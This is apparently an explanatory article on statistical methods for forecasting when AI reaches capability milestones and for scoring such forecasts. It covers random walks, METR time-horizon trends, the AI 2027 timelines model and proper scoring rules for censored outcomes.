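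A simulation of a continuous process can miss a crossing if the path crosses the threshold and returns between two simulated points. For a random walk with a true probability of 57% of crossing within 12 months, a quarterly grid would give 51%. The simulation can also date the first crossing too late. Walter and Wiese show a path that first crosses at time 0.36, but coarser grids put the crossing at 0.45 or 0.47. *Discrete Barrier Approximations* shows that halving the error takes four times as many points.

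For a random walk there is an exact remedy. If two neighbouring points lie distances c and d below the line, the chance that the path crossed between them is

exp(−2cd / (σ²δ)).

If one monthly value is two points below the line and the next is one point below, this comes to 15%. The program then draws a random number to decide whether the crossing happened. If the level changes only at releases, this step would add arrivals that could not have occurred, so the program should leave it out.

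### Which departure matters for a given record

A forecaster can answer some of these questions without statistics, by looking up how often leading models have appeared and checking whether the resolution rule lets a later, lower score undo the milestone. It is harder to tell whether the steps are correlated and whether large jumps occur.

The running example's eight quarterly changes were 1.5, 4.5, 7.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.5 and 4.5 points. To estimate the correlation between neighbouring quarters, we subtract the mean of 3.5 from each, multiply each difference by the next, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared differences. The result is 7/44, or 0.16. With eight changes the standard error is roughly 1/√8, or 0.35, so the record is compatible both with no correlation and with the 0.4 that θ = 0.5 implies. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 25 quarters of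 data.

Measurement error can hide a correlation between neighbouring changes, because an error in one score pushes the changes before and after it in opposite directions. If each score has an error of one point, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear in this record as only 0.11. A forecaster who finds no correlation in noisy scores should not conclude that there is none.

None of the eight changes is negative, but this is almost no evidence that progress is one-way, because a random walk with the same drift and volatility goes eight quarters without a fall 51% of the time. The largest change, 7.5 points, accounts for 36% of the squared differences, which is not unusual for eight draws from a normal distribution. The record doesn't rule out rare breakthroughs either. If one came every four years on average, a two-year record would have a 61% chance of containing none.

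Because single records are such weak evidence, Farmer and Lafond pooled their technologies and tested models by simulation. For each technology, they generated artificial cost records with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one and a chosen value of θ. They hindcast the artificial records in the same way as the real ones, and repeated this many times to see how large the errors should be if the model were true. They rejected a value of θ if the real errors fell outside the simulated range. A forecaster can test any model in the table this way, using several benchmarks together. For correlation and long memory, the most useful comparison is how fast the errors grow with the horizon. For jumps, it is how often a single change is several times the typical size.

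Long memory is the hardest departure to confirm because a drift that changes over time can also make errors grow faster than a random walk allows. Farmer and Lafond point out that with a changing drift, squared errors can grow even faster than the square of the horizon. A short record of AI scores can't show whether good years followed one another because shocks persist or because the underlying rate of progress changed.

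## When the rate of progress itself changes

A forecaster who can't tell whether the rate of progress has changed can give weight to several rates. Suppose AI is equally likely to gain 10 or 18 points a year. The average is still 14, so a trend line drawn at the average rate meets the 14-point target in a year, as before. The deadline probability is the average of the first-passage probabilities at the two rates, again with a volatility of 5:

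| Rate of progress | By 9 months | By 12 months | By 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 9% | 27% | 64% |
| 18 points a year | 51% | 83% | 99% |
| Even odds of 10 or 18 | 30% | 55% | 82% |
| 14 points a year, known | 26% | 57% | 91% |

At 14 points a year, AI would probably not reach the target within nine months. A rate of 18 would raise the probability of meeting that deadline by about 25 percentage points, while a rate of 10 would lower it by about 17. With an 18-month deadline, AI would probably reach the target at a rate of 14, so the faster rate adds only eight percentage points and the slower one removes more than 25. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the probability of arrival for early deadlines and lowers it for late ones. It also moves the mean arrival time from 12 months to 13.1, because reaching the target takes an average of 16.8 months at the slower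 rate and 9.3 at the faster one.

The weights should change as scores come in. If AI has gained x points after t years, the odds of 18 against 10 are multiplied by

exp(8(x − 14t) / 25),

where 8 is the difference between the rates, 14 their average and 25 the squared volatility. A gain of nine points in the first six months raises the weight on the fast rate from 50% to 65%, and a gain of three lowers it to 22%. Bad news then counts twice, since it leaves more points to go and makes a slow rate more likely. After a gain of three, the chance of still meeting the 12-month deadline is 13%, compared with 17% if the rate were known to be 14.

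These weights change slowly. If AI gained exactly 18 points a year, the weight on 18 would take 2.3 years to rise from 50% to 95%. There was a similar period of doubt about how fast METR's time horizons were growing. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, and noted that it might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, based on only six data points. The January 2026 update, which included more models, supported the faster rate.

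### A steeper line or a single step

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic presents the same problem with a larger change. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. METR's 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. In the running example, a forecaster who sees an even chance that the rate has doubled to 28 should raise the nine-month probability from 26% to 61%.

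A burst of high scores can also come from a single jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. A jump shortens the distance to a target once, while a faster rate brings each later target forward by more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included.

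Whether the speed-up continues depends partly on its cause. If it comes mostly from AI's contribution to research, as METR guesses, better models could speed progress up further, whereas the effect of a one-off improvement in training data would eventually end. Outsiders can't check the cause well because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to say exactly how much.

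### Four curves through the same points

The rate of progress can change gradually. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, tries four shapes for the growth of AI ability. It jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty, and allows tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty. On this ability scale, a straight line means that the time horizon doubles at a constant pace, here every 4.3 months. The quadratic and power-law curves bend upward, and the saturating curve levels off.

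All four fit the existing results about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% success. The last column is a rough calculation that treats each interval as a bell curve.

| Shape | Mean date | 95% interval | Probability by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | 1% |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | 62% |
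| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | 46% |
| Saturating | almost never | – | about 0% |

Weighting the four shapes equally gives a probability of 27%, though none of them gives a probability close to that on its own. The shapes fit the data about equally well, so the forecaster has to choose the weights based on views about what drives progress. The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

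One of the METR researchers who replied in the comments thought the candidate curves would fit much worse if they also had to cover METR's older data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected a straight line or a slightly bent power law to do best. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. However, the longer record has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

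The other dispute was about horizons at 80% success. The reanalysis had concluded that METR's were about ten times too long because METR considered only tasks of typical difficulty for their length. METR's researchers answered that its fitted curve already reflects much of the variation in difficulty. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while the reanalysis had about 110 minutes for typical tasks and five for randomly chosen ones. A statistician who works with METR got horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar model, and suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. The reanalysis's author conceded that METR's method doesn't measure typical tasks, but not that it measures random ones. The definition matters about as much to a forecaster as the shape of the curve. On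 the straight line, switching from typical tasks to randomly chosen ones moves the date for a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

Later measurements tend to support faster growth. The reanalysis's dates appear to assume a calendar month of about 730 hours, since the same line would reach a 167-hour working month about nine months earlier. Counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling gives horizons of about five to seven hours for February to April 2026. METR measured 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.7 for GPT-5.4 and 17.4 for the early Claude Mythos Preview. Two of the three are well above the line, but their intervals are wide, and two strong models from one company could also reflect a lasting jump in a straight trend rather than faster growth. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months from 17.4 hours, it will reach 730 hours in March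 2028, which is the early end of the straight line's interval but four months after the quadratic's mean.

### How the AI 2027 model produced its dates

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, supplied the quantitative forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Their milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. Each run of the simulation does the following:

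1. It draws the 80% time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central value was ten years of work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
2. It draws the current doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months and an 80% range from 2.5 to 9.
3. It picks the shape of growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance to constant doubling times, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more.
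4. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, it adds up the doublings needed to reach the required horizon.
5. It shortens the result because AI will help with research, adds time for making the system fast and cheap enough, and allows for companies having better models internally than in public.

Many runs give the distribution of dates. Unlike a random walk, each run is deterministic once its inputs are set, so all the spread in dates comes from uncertainty about the inputs.

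The choice in step 3 has a large effect. With the central doubling time and a working month of 167 hours, the fourth step takes this long:

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With constant doubling times this adds more than two years, but with shrinking ones it adds less than eight months. The reason is that the shrinking doubling times have a finite sum,

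4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value and whatever the requirement. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in March 2025 would still reach Jurkovic's requirement just before then.

This was the main objection of titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. The 10% had little justification, and the original model treated it as known exactly. The assumed help from AI also shortened doubling times that were supposed to be constant. To show how little the data constrained the curve, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results. The curves almost matched over the past, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

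Lifland, replying also for Kokotajlo, accepted several corrections and awarded titotal a $500 bounty, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. He had already revised the model in response to feedback, partly by making the 10% uncertain, and his median from the time-horizon method moved from 2027 to 2029. I think titotal was right about the curve, which means the early dates came mostly from an assumption rather than from METR's data, though that doesn't make them wrong.

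### Revisions up to November 2026

The group later built a new model and changed the milestone to an *automated coder*, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so the old and new medians don't form a single series. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

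By August 2026, the authors had lost confidence in time horizons as the main input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, and that people disagree strongly about how much the growth in horizons will accelerate. The forecast became a weighted mixture of three methods. The method with the most weight uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the other two use time horizons and company revenue.

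A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds only three and a half months, so the required level matters much less than it did with time horizons. But the current level is harder to measure, because much of the evidence is employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

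The same update found that progress was running at about 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a factor that high by November 2026.

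They responded by keeping only the simulated paths that matched the new estimate. This is the same reweighting as with the 10- and 18-point rates, but with thousands of combinations of inputs instead of two. The remaining paths had a median of February 2027 for a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. The median was later when the paths also had to match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise on a typical path that matches only the November figure.

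Filtering can only choose among paths the model already contains. When the evidence falls in the outer 4%, the result depends on a few unusual combinations of inputs and on a part of the model that nobody had much reason to check. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also ran simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and each of the forecasters came to think that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates a lot.

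### When progress feeds on itself

If AI improves AI research, the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. Li and colleagues start from a standard equation for this feedback,

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + ε),

where A is the quality of AI software. If ε is zero, A grows exponentially. If ε is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last and A becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the *AI 2027* model. Li and colleagues take ε = 0.39 from an earlier working paper. With growth initially equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the explosion comes after 16.65 months.

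The equation gives a single date because it treats progress as smooth. If progress instead comes in the randomly timed, equal-sized improvements of their model, arriving at a rate proportional to A^ε, the date becomes a distribution, and its width depends heavily on how large the improvements are:

| Each improvement raises A by | Mean time to explosion | 90% range | Probability within 12 months |
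|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | practically 0% |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold increase) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

If each improvement doubles A, the average wait is 4.5 months for the first, 3.4 for the second and 2.6 for the third, each about 76% of the one before. These three waits make up more than half of the total, so the date depends largely on chance in a few waits. If each improvement is 1%, the random variation averages out over hundreds of short waits.

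Most milestones are finite levels, and feedback matters less for the nearer ones. An eightfold improvement, or three doublings, would take 10.6 months on average with this feedback and 13.5 months without it.

The time remaining before the explosion stays equally uncertain, relative to its mean, as the explosion gets closer. When each improvement is a doubling, the mean remaining time is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. If doublings currently take two months, the 90% range is about four to 14 months.

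The size of ε is uncertain, and this matters most for late dates. Li and colleagues use a published 90% interval for ε that includes both negative and positive values, and get a 74% chance that an explosion happens. If it does, the median wait in the smooth version is 17.3 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years. Values of ε just above zero give extremely long waits, so the mean wait is infinite, as it is for a random walk without drift.

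Acceleration may also be hard to detect in time. Suppose an observer knows both possible rates in advance and wants to distinguish this process from steady exponential growth with a 5% risk of error either way. With improvements of 1%, the observer can decide after 6.6 months on average, when ten months remain. With doublings, the observer needs 17.3 months on average, and less than two months remain.

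Li and colleagues warn that all these dates are "not empirical forecasts of AI development". Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data.

### When progress slows

Self-reinforcing growth can stop reinforcing itself. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve for such growth to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the predicted growth.

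In the AI model, A never becomes infinite if there is a fixed delay before each improvement starts to help research. Growth would still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of A would eventually double about every six months. A also stays finite if the arrival rate of improvements levels off, as physical limits would eventually require.

For a deadline forecast, the most important change in the rate of progress is a leveling off below the target, because AI would then never reach it. Any chance of such a ceiling keeps the arrival distribution below 100%, however distant the deadline. Suppose the chance is 10% in the running example. The probabilities then fall from 26%, 57% and 91% to 23%, 51% and 82%. If the forecaster later learns only that AI still hasn't reached the target after 18 months, the probability of a ceiling rises from 10% to 55%, because a miss that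 late would be unusual without one.

It is very difficult to estimate a ceiling from early data. The usual curve for saturation is the logistic,

score = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling and t₀ the date at which the score reaches half of it. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly L × exp(k(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. Doubling L and moving t₀ later by ln 2 / k leaves the early curve unchanged, so early scores can't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Lifland and Jurkovic met this problem with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which they expected scores to follow a logistic curve. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and found that changing it by 0.25 moved the date for a score of 1.5 by around half a year. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fitted curve had already nearly reached it.

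A forecaster's choice of curves can also rule out a slowdown in advance. When Epoch AI compared trends, it constrained the quadratic, power-law, exponential and logarithmic curves so that they could only accelerate or stay straight. Its fits with separate straight lines could still show a slowdown.

Progress may also slow without reaching a ceiling, for example if companies can no longer increase computing power as quickly. If the rate in the running example halves to seven points a year after the first year, the probability of arrival by 18 months falls from 91% to 81%, while the forecasts for nine and 12 months don't change. Resource limits therefore matter most for distant deadlines. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow in later years. As a result, new data can make its forecasts less certain. If a milestone starts to look further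 away, more of the probability falls in years of slow growth, where it spreads over a longer period.

Some forecasters allow for unknown obstacles by lowering the model's probabilities. In the August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. This has about the same effect as giving a one-in-eight weight to a scenario in which the automated coder doesn't arrive by January 2035.

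Since that update, the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, a missed deadline doesn't show that such a forecast was wrong. The scorer has to decide before the deadline how large a slowdown would void the forecast, because otherwise almost any new regulation could be used to excuse a miss.

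## Scoring forecasts that have settled and forecasts still open

In the running example, the random walk gives a 56.9% chance that AI gains the 14 points within 12 months. The forecast's Brier score is 0.19 if AI gains them in 11 months and 0.32 if it takes 14 months.

A scorer who has the whole arrival distribution can repeat this for every other deadline:

| Deadline | Probability | Brier score, arrival after 11 months | Brier score, arrival after 14 months |
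|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 9 months | 26% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 12 months | 57% | 0.186 | 0.324 |
| 15 months | 79% | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 18 months | 91% | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The two columns differ only for deadlines between 11 and 14 months, because every other deadline question has the same answer under both outcomes.

### Adding up the deadlines

The CRPS is the area under the curve of Brier scores when the deadline runs continuously from zero to infinity. If P(s) is the probability of arrival by time s, and the milestone arrives at time t, then

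CRPS = ∫₀ᵗ P(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − P(s))² ds.

The first integral covers the deadlines before AI arrives, and the second covers those after. The result has the same unit as the deadlines. For the random walk, it is 0.95 months if AI arrives after 11 months and 1.60 months if it arrives after 14.

A forecast of a single date is a distribution that jumps from 0% to 100% on that date. If the forecast is 12 months and the milestone arrives after 14, the forecast is completely wrong for deadlines between 12 and 14 months and completely right for all others, so the area is two months. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that the CRPS of a single value is always its absolute error. A scorer can therefore use the CRPS to compare people who give only a date with people who give a distribution.

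They also give a second formula, which is easier to use with simulated arrival dates:

CRPS = (average distance from a simulated date to the actual date) − ½ × (average distance between two simulated dates).

For an arrival after 11 months, the CRPS is 3.28 − 2.33 = 0.95 months. If the random walk is the right model, its expected CRPS equals the second number, 2.33 months, while a forecast of 12 months with no spread has an expected absolute error of 3.3 months. Stating the spread as well as the date therefore improves the expected score by about a month.

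### Cutting the score off at the evaluation date

Suppose the scorer has to report after 12 months and AI still hasn't reached the target. The arrival date is *right-censored*, meaning the scorer knows only that it falls after month 12. The scorer can't calculate the full CRPS until the actual date is known.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, set out which scores still work in this situation. Their approach, which builds on a general theory of scoring only part of a distribution, is to ignore all deadlines after the evaluation date. If that date is c, the cut-off CRPS is

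- ∫₀ᶜ P(s)² ds if the milestone hasn't arrived by c, and
- ∫₀ᵗ P(s)² ds + ∫ₜᶜ (1 − P(s))² ds if it arrived at time t before c.

Honest reporting remains optimal for deadlines up to c. At c, the scorer knows the outcome for each of these deadlines, even if the milestone has not arrived, and the Brier score for each is proper. The forecaster's expectations about later dates do not affect the score, so it rewards neither honesty nor exaggeration about them.

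The logarithmic score has a cut-off version too. With g(t) as the probability density of arrival at time t, it is

- −ln(1 − P(c)) if the milestone hasn't arrived by c, and
- −ln g(t) if it arrived at time t before c.

At 12 months, this gives the random walk a score of −ln 0.431 = 0.84 if AI hasn't arrived. If AI arrived after 11 months, when the forecast's density was 0.103 a month, the score is −ln 0.103 = 2.27. Measuring time in years instead would lower every forecaster's score for that arrival by 2.48, in this case to −0.21, so the differences between forecasters would stay the same.

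The next table gives the CRPS of three forecasts in months. The constant hazard has the same mean arrival time as the random walk.

| Forecast | Arrival after 11 months | Arrival after 14 months | Not yet after 12 months, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| Constant hazard | 2.60 | 3.47 | 2.02 |
| Bare date of 12 months | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The constant hazard does worst because it assigned so much probability to early deadlines. The bare date gets a perfect score in the last column because AI missed every deadline before 12 months, as the date implied. But by 14 months the bare date is off by two months, and the error grows by a month with each further month of waiting.

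The 0.61 in the last column covers fewer deadlines than the 0.95 in the first, so it isn't a better score. If the scorer also applies the 12-month cut-off to the arrival after 11 months, that score falls from 0.95 to 0.57. The random walk's expected score with that cut-off is 1.05, so both outcomes score better than average. Scores are comparable only between forecasts of the same milestones with the same cut-off.

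Many AI forecasts stop at some year or allow that the milestone may never arrive. The cut-off makes these forecasts easier to score, because the score needs only the probabilities up to c. A forecaster who gives probabilities for each year only up to 2030 can get a complete score at any evaluation date until then. If the forecast is a set of simulated dates, the scorer replaces every simulated or actual date later than c with c and then uses the same formula as before.

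### Why scoring only the settled cases fails

Dropping the open milestones may seem more natural than cutting off the scores. Taggart, Loveday and Louis tested this with five simulated forecasters and 10,000 events. Three of the forecasters had different amounts of information. The other two had a bias, one towards early dates and the other towards late ones. Lower scores are better:

| Score | Little information | Some information | Best informed | Biased early | Biased late |
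|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, only events settled within 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Survival-CRPS at 2 months | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Cut-off CRPS at 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| Cut-off CRPS at 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
| Cut-off logarithmic score at 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |

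About 21% of the events had happened within four months. When only those events counted, the forecaster biased towards early dates came first, but the best-informed forecaster came first every time under the cut-off scores.

The settled events are the ones that came early, so a forecaster can score well on them by predicting that every event will come early. In the running example, 57% of arrivals come within 12 months and 26% within nine. Among the arrivals within 12 months, 45% come within nine. A forecaster whose score will count only those arrivals can expect the best score by reporting 45% for the nine-month deadline, although the true probability is 26%.

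The *survival-CRPS*, in the second row, scores an open case only on deadlines up to the evaluation date, as the cut-off CRPS does, but scores a settled case on all deadlines to infinity. *Countdown Regression* (2018), which proposed the score for predicting patients' survival, described it as proper. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) disputes this, and the running example shows how a forecaster could exploit the score. Deadlines beyond 12 months count only when AI has already arrived, so the best report for all of them is 100%. A forecaster who believes in the random walk and reports it honestly expects a survival-CRPS of 1.27 months. Keeping the same curve up to 12 months and then jumping to 100% lowers the expected score to 1.05 months. Someone who claims that AI is practically certain to arrive just after the evaluation date would therefore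 beat an honest forecaster with the same knowledge.

Filling in the missing part of the score from the forecaster's own distribution is also unsafe. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) tested scores that weight open cases by the forecast being evaluated, and found that these scores could rank a worse forecast above the true distribution. Scorers have to treat open cases the same way for all forecasters.

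The choice between valid cut-offs can change which forecaster wins. In the table, the forecaster biased towards late dates wins at six months but narrowly loses at 12 to the one with some information. The late-biased forecaster had useful knowledge about early events and did better on deadlines up to about six and a half months. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things, but the scorer should choose the evaluation date before seeing the rankings. A plot of the average Brier score against the deadline shows where each forecaster does well without relying on a single cut-off.

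The method also works when most cases are open. Taggart, Loveday and Louis used it to compare two systems that forecast when an Australian river will first reach flood level, a first-passage problem like the AI milestone. In more than 81% of 665 cases, the river did not reach the minor flood level within the seven days of the forecast. The systems' cut-off CRPS scores still differed, at 3.3 and 3.7 hours.

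### Medians survive the cut-off, but means do not

Many forecasters give only one date. If it is a median, the scorer can cap both the forecast date and the actual date at c, then take the absolute difference. If the median is 11.3 months and the milestone has not arrived by c = 12 months, the error so far is 0.7 months. Taggart, Loveday and Louis prove that the optimal report under this score is the true median, or any date beyond c if the median lies there.

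The same approach works for any other percentile with a lopsided version of the absolute error. For a date x that should have a probability α of arrival before it, the penalty is

- α × (t − x) if the milestone arrives after x, and
- (1 − α) × (x − t) if it arrives before x,

again with x and t no later than c. For a 90th percentile, each month by which AI is later than the date costs nine times as much as a month by which it is earlier. A forecaster's 80% range consists of a 10th and a 90th percentile, so the scorer can add the two penalties.

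High percentiles may contribute little for a long time. In the simulation, two forecasters' 90th percentiles were both beyond six months in about 97% of cases. With a six-month cut-off, 10,000 events were too few to separate the forecasters reliably, even though one had more information. Ranking them required a repeat with 500,000 events.

No score of this kind works for means. Suppose two forecasters agree on the random walk's probabilities up to 18 months, including the 91% chance of arrival by then. If the milestone arrives later, the first expects it at about 21 months on average, as the random walk implies, so the overall mean is 12 months. The second expects it at 36 months on average, so the overall mean is 13.3 months. They disagree only about what happens after 18 months, so no score based on observations up to then can reward the first for reporting 12 and the second for reporting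 13.3. Medians don't have this problem, because both forecasters have a median of 11.3 months.

A date for an AI milestone read off a trend line is a mean, and a scorer can't fairly evaluate a list of such dates as means while some of the milestones remain open. The scorer could wait until all the milestones have arrived and then use squared error, but some may never arrive, and any chance of that makes the true mean infinite. It is better to have the forecaster convert each date into a median before the outcomes are known. The forecaster then has to state a spread, because the gap between the mean and the median depends on the volatility.

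Scoring the means as if they were medians can give the wrong ranking even without censoring. In the simulation, once all events had happened, the early-biased forecaster's means had an absolute error of 0.706 months, and the best-informed forecaster's means had an error of 0.729 months. When medians were scored instead, the best-informed forecaster had the lower error, 0.686 months against 0.754.

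### Forecasts issued on different dates

AI forecasts in a set are usually made on many dates but evaluated on one. Suppose forecasters made 100 forecasts a year ago and another 100 nine months ago, each giving a 57% chance of arrival within 12 months. If the random walk is right, about 57 of the older forecasts will have come true and 43 will have failed. About 26 of the newer ones will have come true already, and 74 will still be open. Dropping only the 74 open forecasts leaves 83 successes in 126 cases, or 66%. A forecaster who had said 66% throughout would then appear better calibrated than those who gave the correct 57%.

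Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, propose counting a forecast only once its deadline has passed, even if the milestone is reached earlier. The 26 early successes are therefore left out until their deadline, as are the 74 open cases. For the cut-off CRPS, the cut-off in the example is 12 months for the older forecasts and nine months for the newer ones.

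Researchers came across the problem while predicting when customers of a music streaming service would cancel. The data ended on 29 January 2017, so recent subscribers had shorter records. One method left out customers whose records were too short, which biased its predictions towards cancellation, while another took the incomplete records into account. For long horizons, a common version of the Brier score nevertheless favoured the biased method. That version gives some cases extra weight to make up for the missing ones, but it assumed that the length of a customer's record was unrelated to the customer's characteristics.

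A similar selection effect can reveal answers to AI systems that make forecasts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined tests built from questions whose answers were already known. One test, limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024, asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" would not have been certain until 2036, so anyone who knows the question has resolved can infer that the answer is "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that test, and at least 10% of those in another, had this flaw. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test, which for AI milestones is the same rule as Kvamme and Borgan's.

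All these remedies assume the scorer knows the evaluation date for every forecast. Sometimes observation ends unexpectedly, for example when maintainers retire a benchmark. Jonkers and colleagues account for random endings by giving less weight to deadlines that the scorer might not have been able to observe. If AI reaches the milestone after 11 months and the benchmark has a 5% chance of ending in any month, the 15-month deadline, four months later, gets a weight of 0.95⁴, or 81%. This weighting is valid only if, given what is already known, the ending is independent of when the milestone would have arrived. Retiring a benchmark because AI is close to solving it breaks this condition, which is another reason to name a second evaluator in the resolution rule.

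### When forecasters change their minds

Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. In the running example, a forecaster who knows the exact odds expects a Brier score of 0.25 a year before the deadline. With six months left, the same forecaster can see how far AI has come and expects 0.16. Someone who joins halfway can therefore have a better average score than someone who forecast from the beginning, without being any more skilful.

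A scorer can deal with this by taking a snapshot of each person's current forecast on fixed dates, for example 12, six and three months before each deadline. If AI has already reached the milestone by one of these dates, the scorer can leave that snapshot out. Leaving it out introduces no bias, because the forecasters also knew by then that the question was settled. The bias described above came from selecting cases by what happened after the forecast.

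Scorers should not choose snapshot dates by counting back from a milestone's arrival. If they score the forecasts people held one month before each milestone arrived, whoever always predicts arrival within a month will win.

The alternative is to average the score over the whole time a question is open, so every revision counts in proportion to how long it stood. This uses more information and rewards prompt updating. But it creates a bad incentive when a question closes early only if the answer is "yes", as a deadline question about a milestone does. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw in the score used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

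They give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for a year and resolves to "no". During the first two weeks, a forecaster reports p. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's entire life, and the score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of the average, and the forecaster can report 0% for the other 50 weeks without any penalty. The expected score is therefore

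0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest at p = 74%. Someone who believes 10% should report 74%.

The incentive is weaker for a milestone that AI approaches steadily. In the running example, the forecast for the first month has a weight of 1/12 if AI misses the 12-month deadline, 1/11 if it reaches the milestone after 11 months and 1/6 if it does so after six. Averaged over the possible arrival dates, a forecaster who believes the probability is 57% gets the best expected score by reporting 65% in the first month. This distortion is still large enough to affect a comparison between forecasters.

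It is hard to know how often people have responded to this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, on which the crowd's probabilities started too high, as the flaw would encourage. They don't think the forecasters did this deliberately. People may have learned from their scores that high early probabilities do better.

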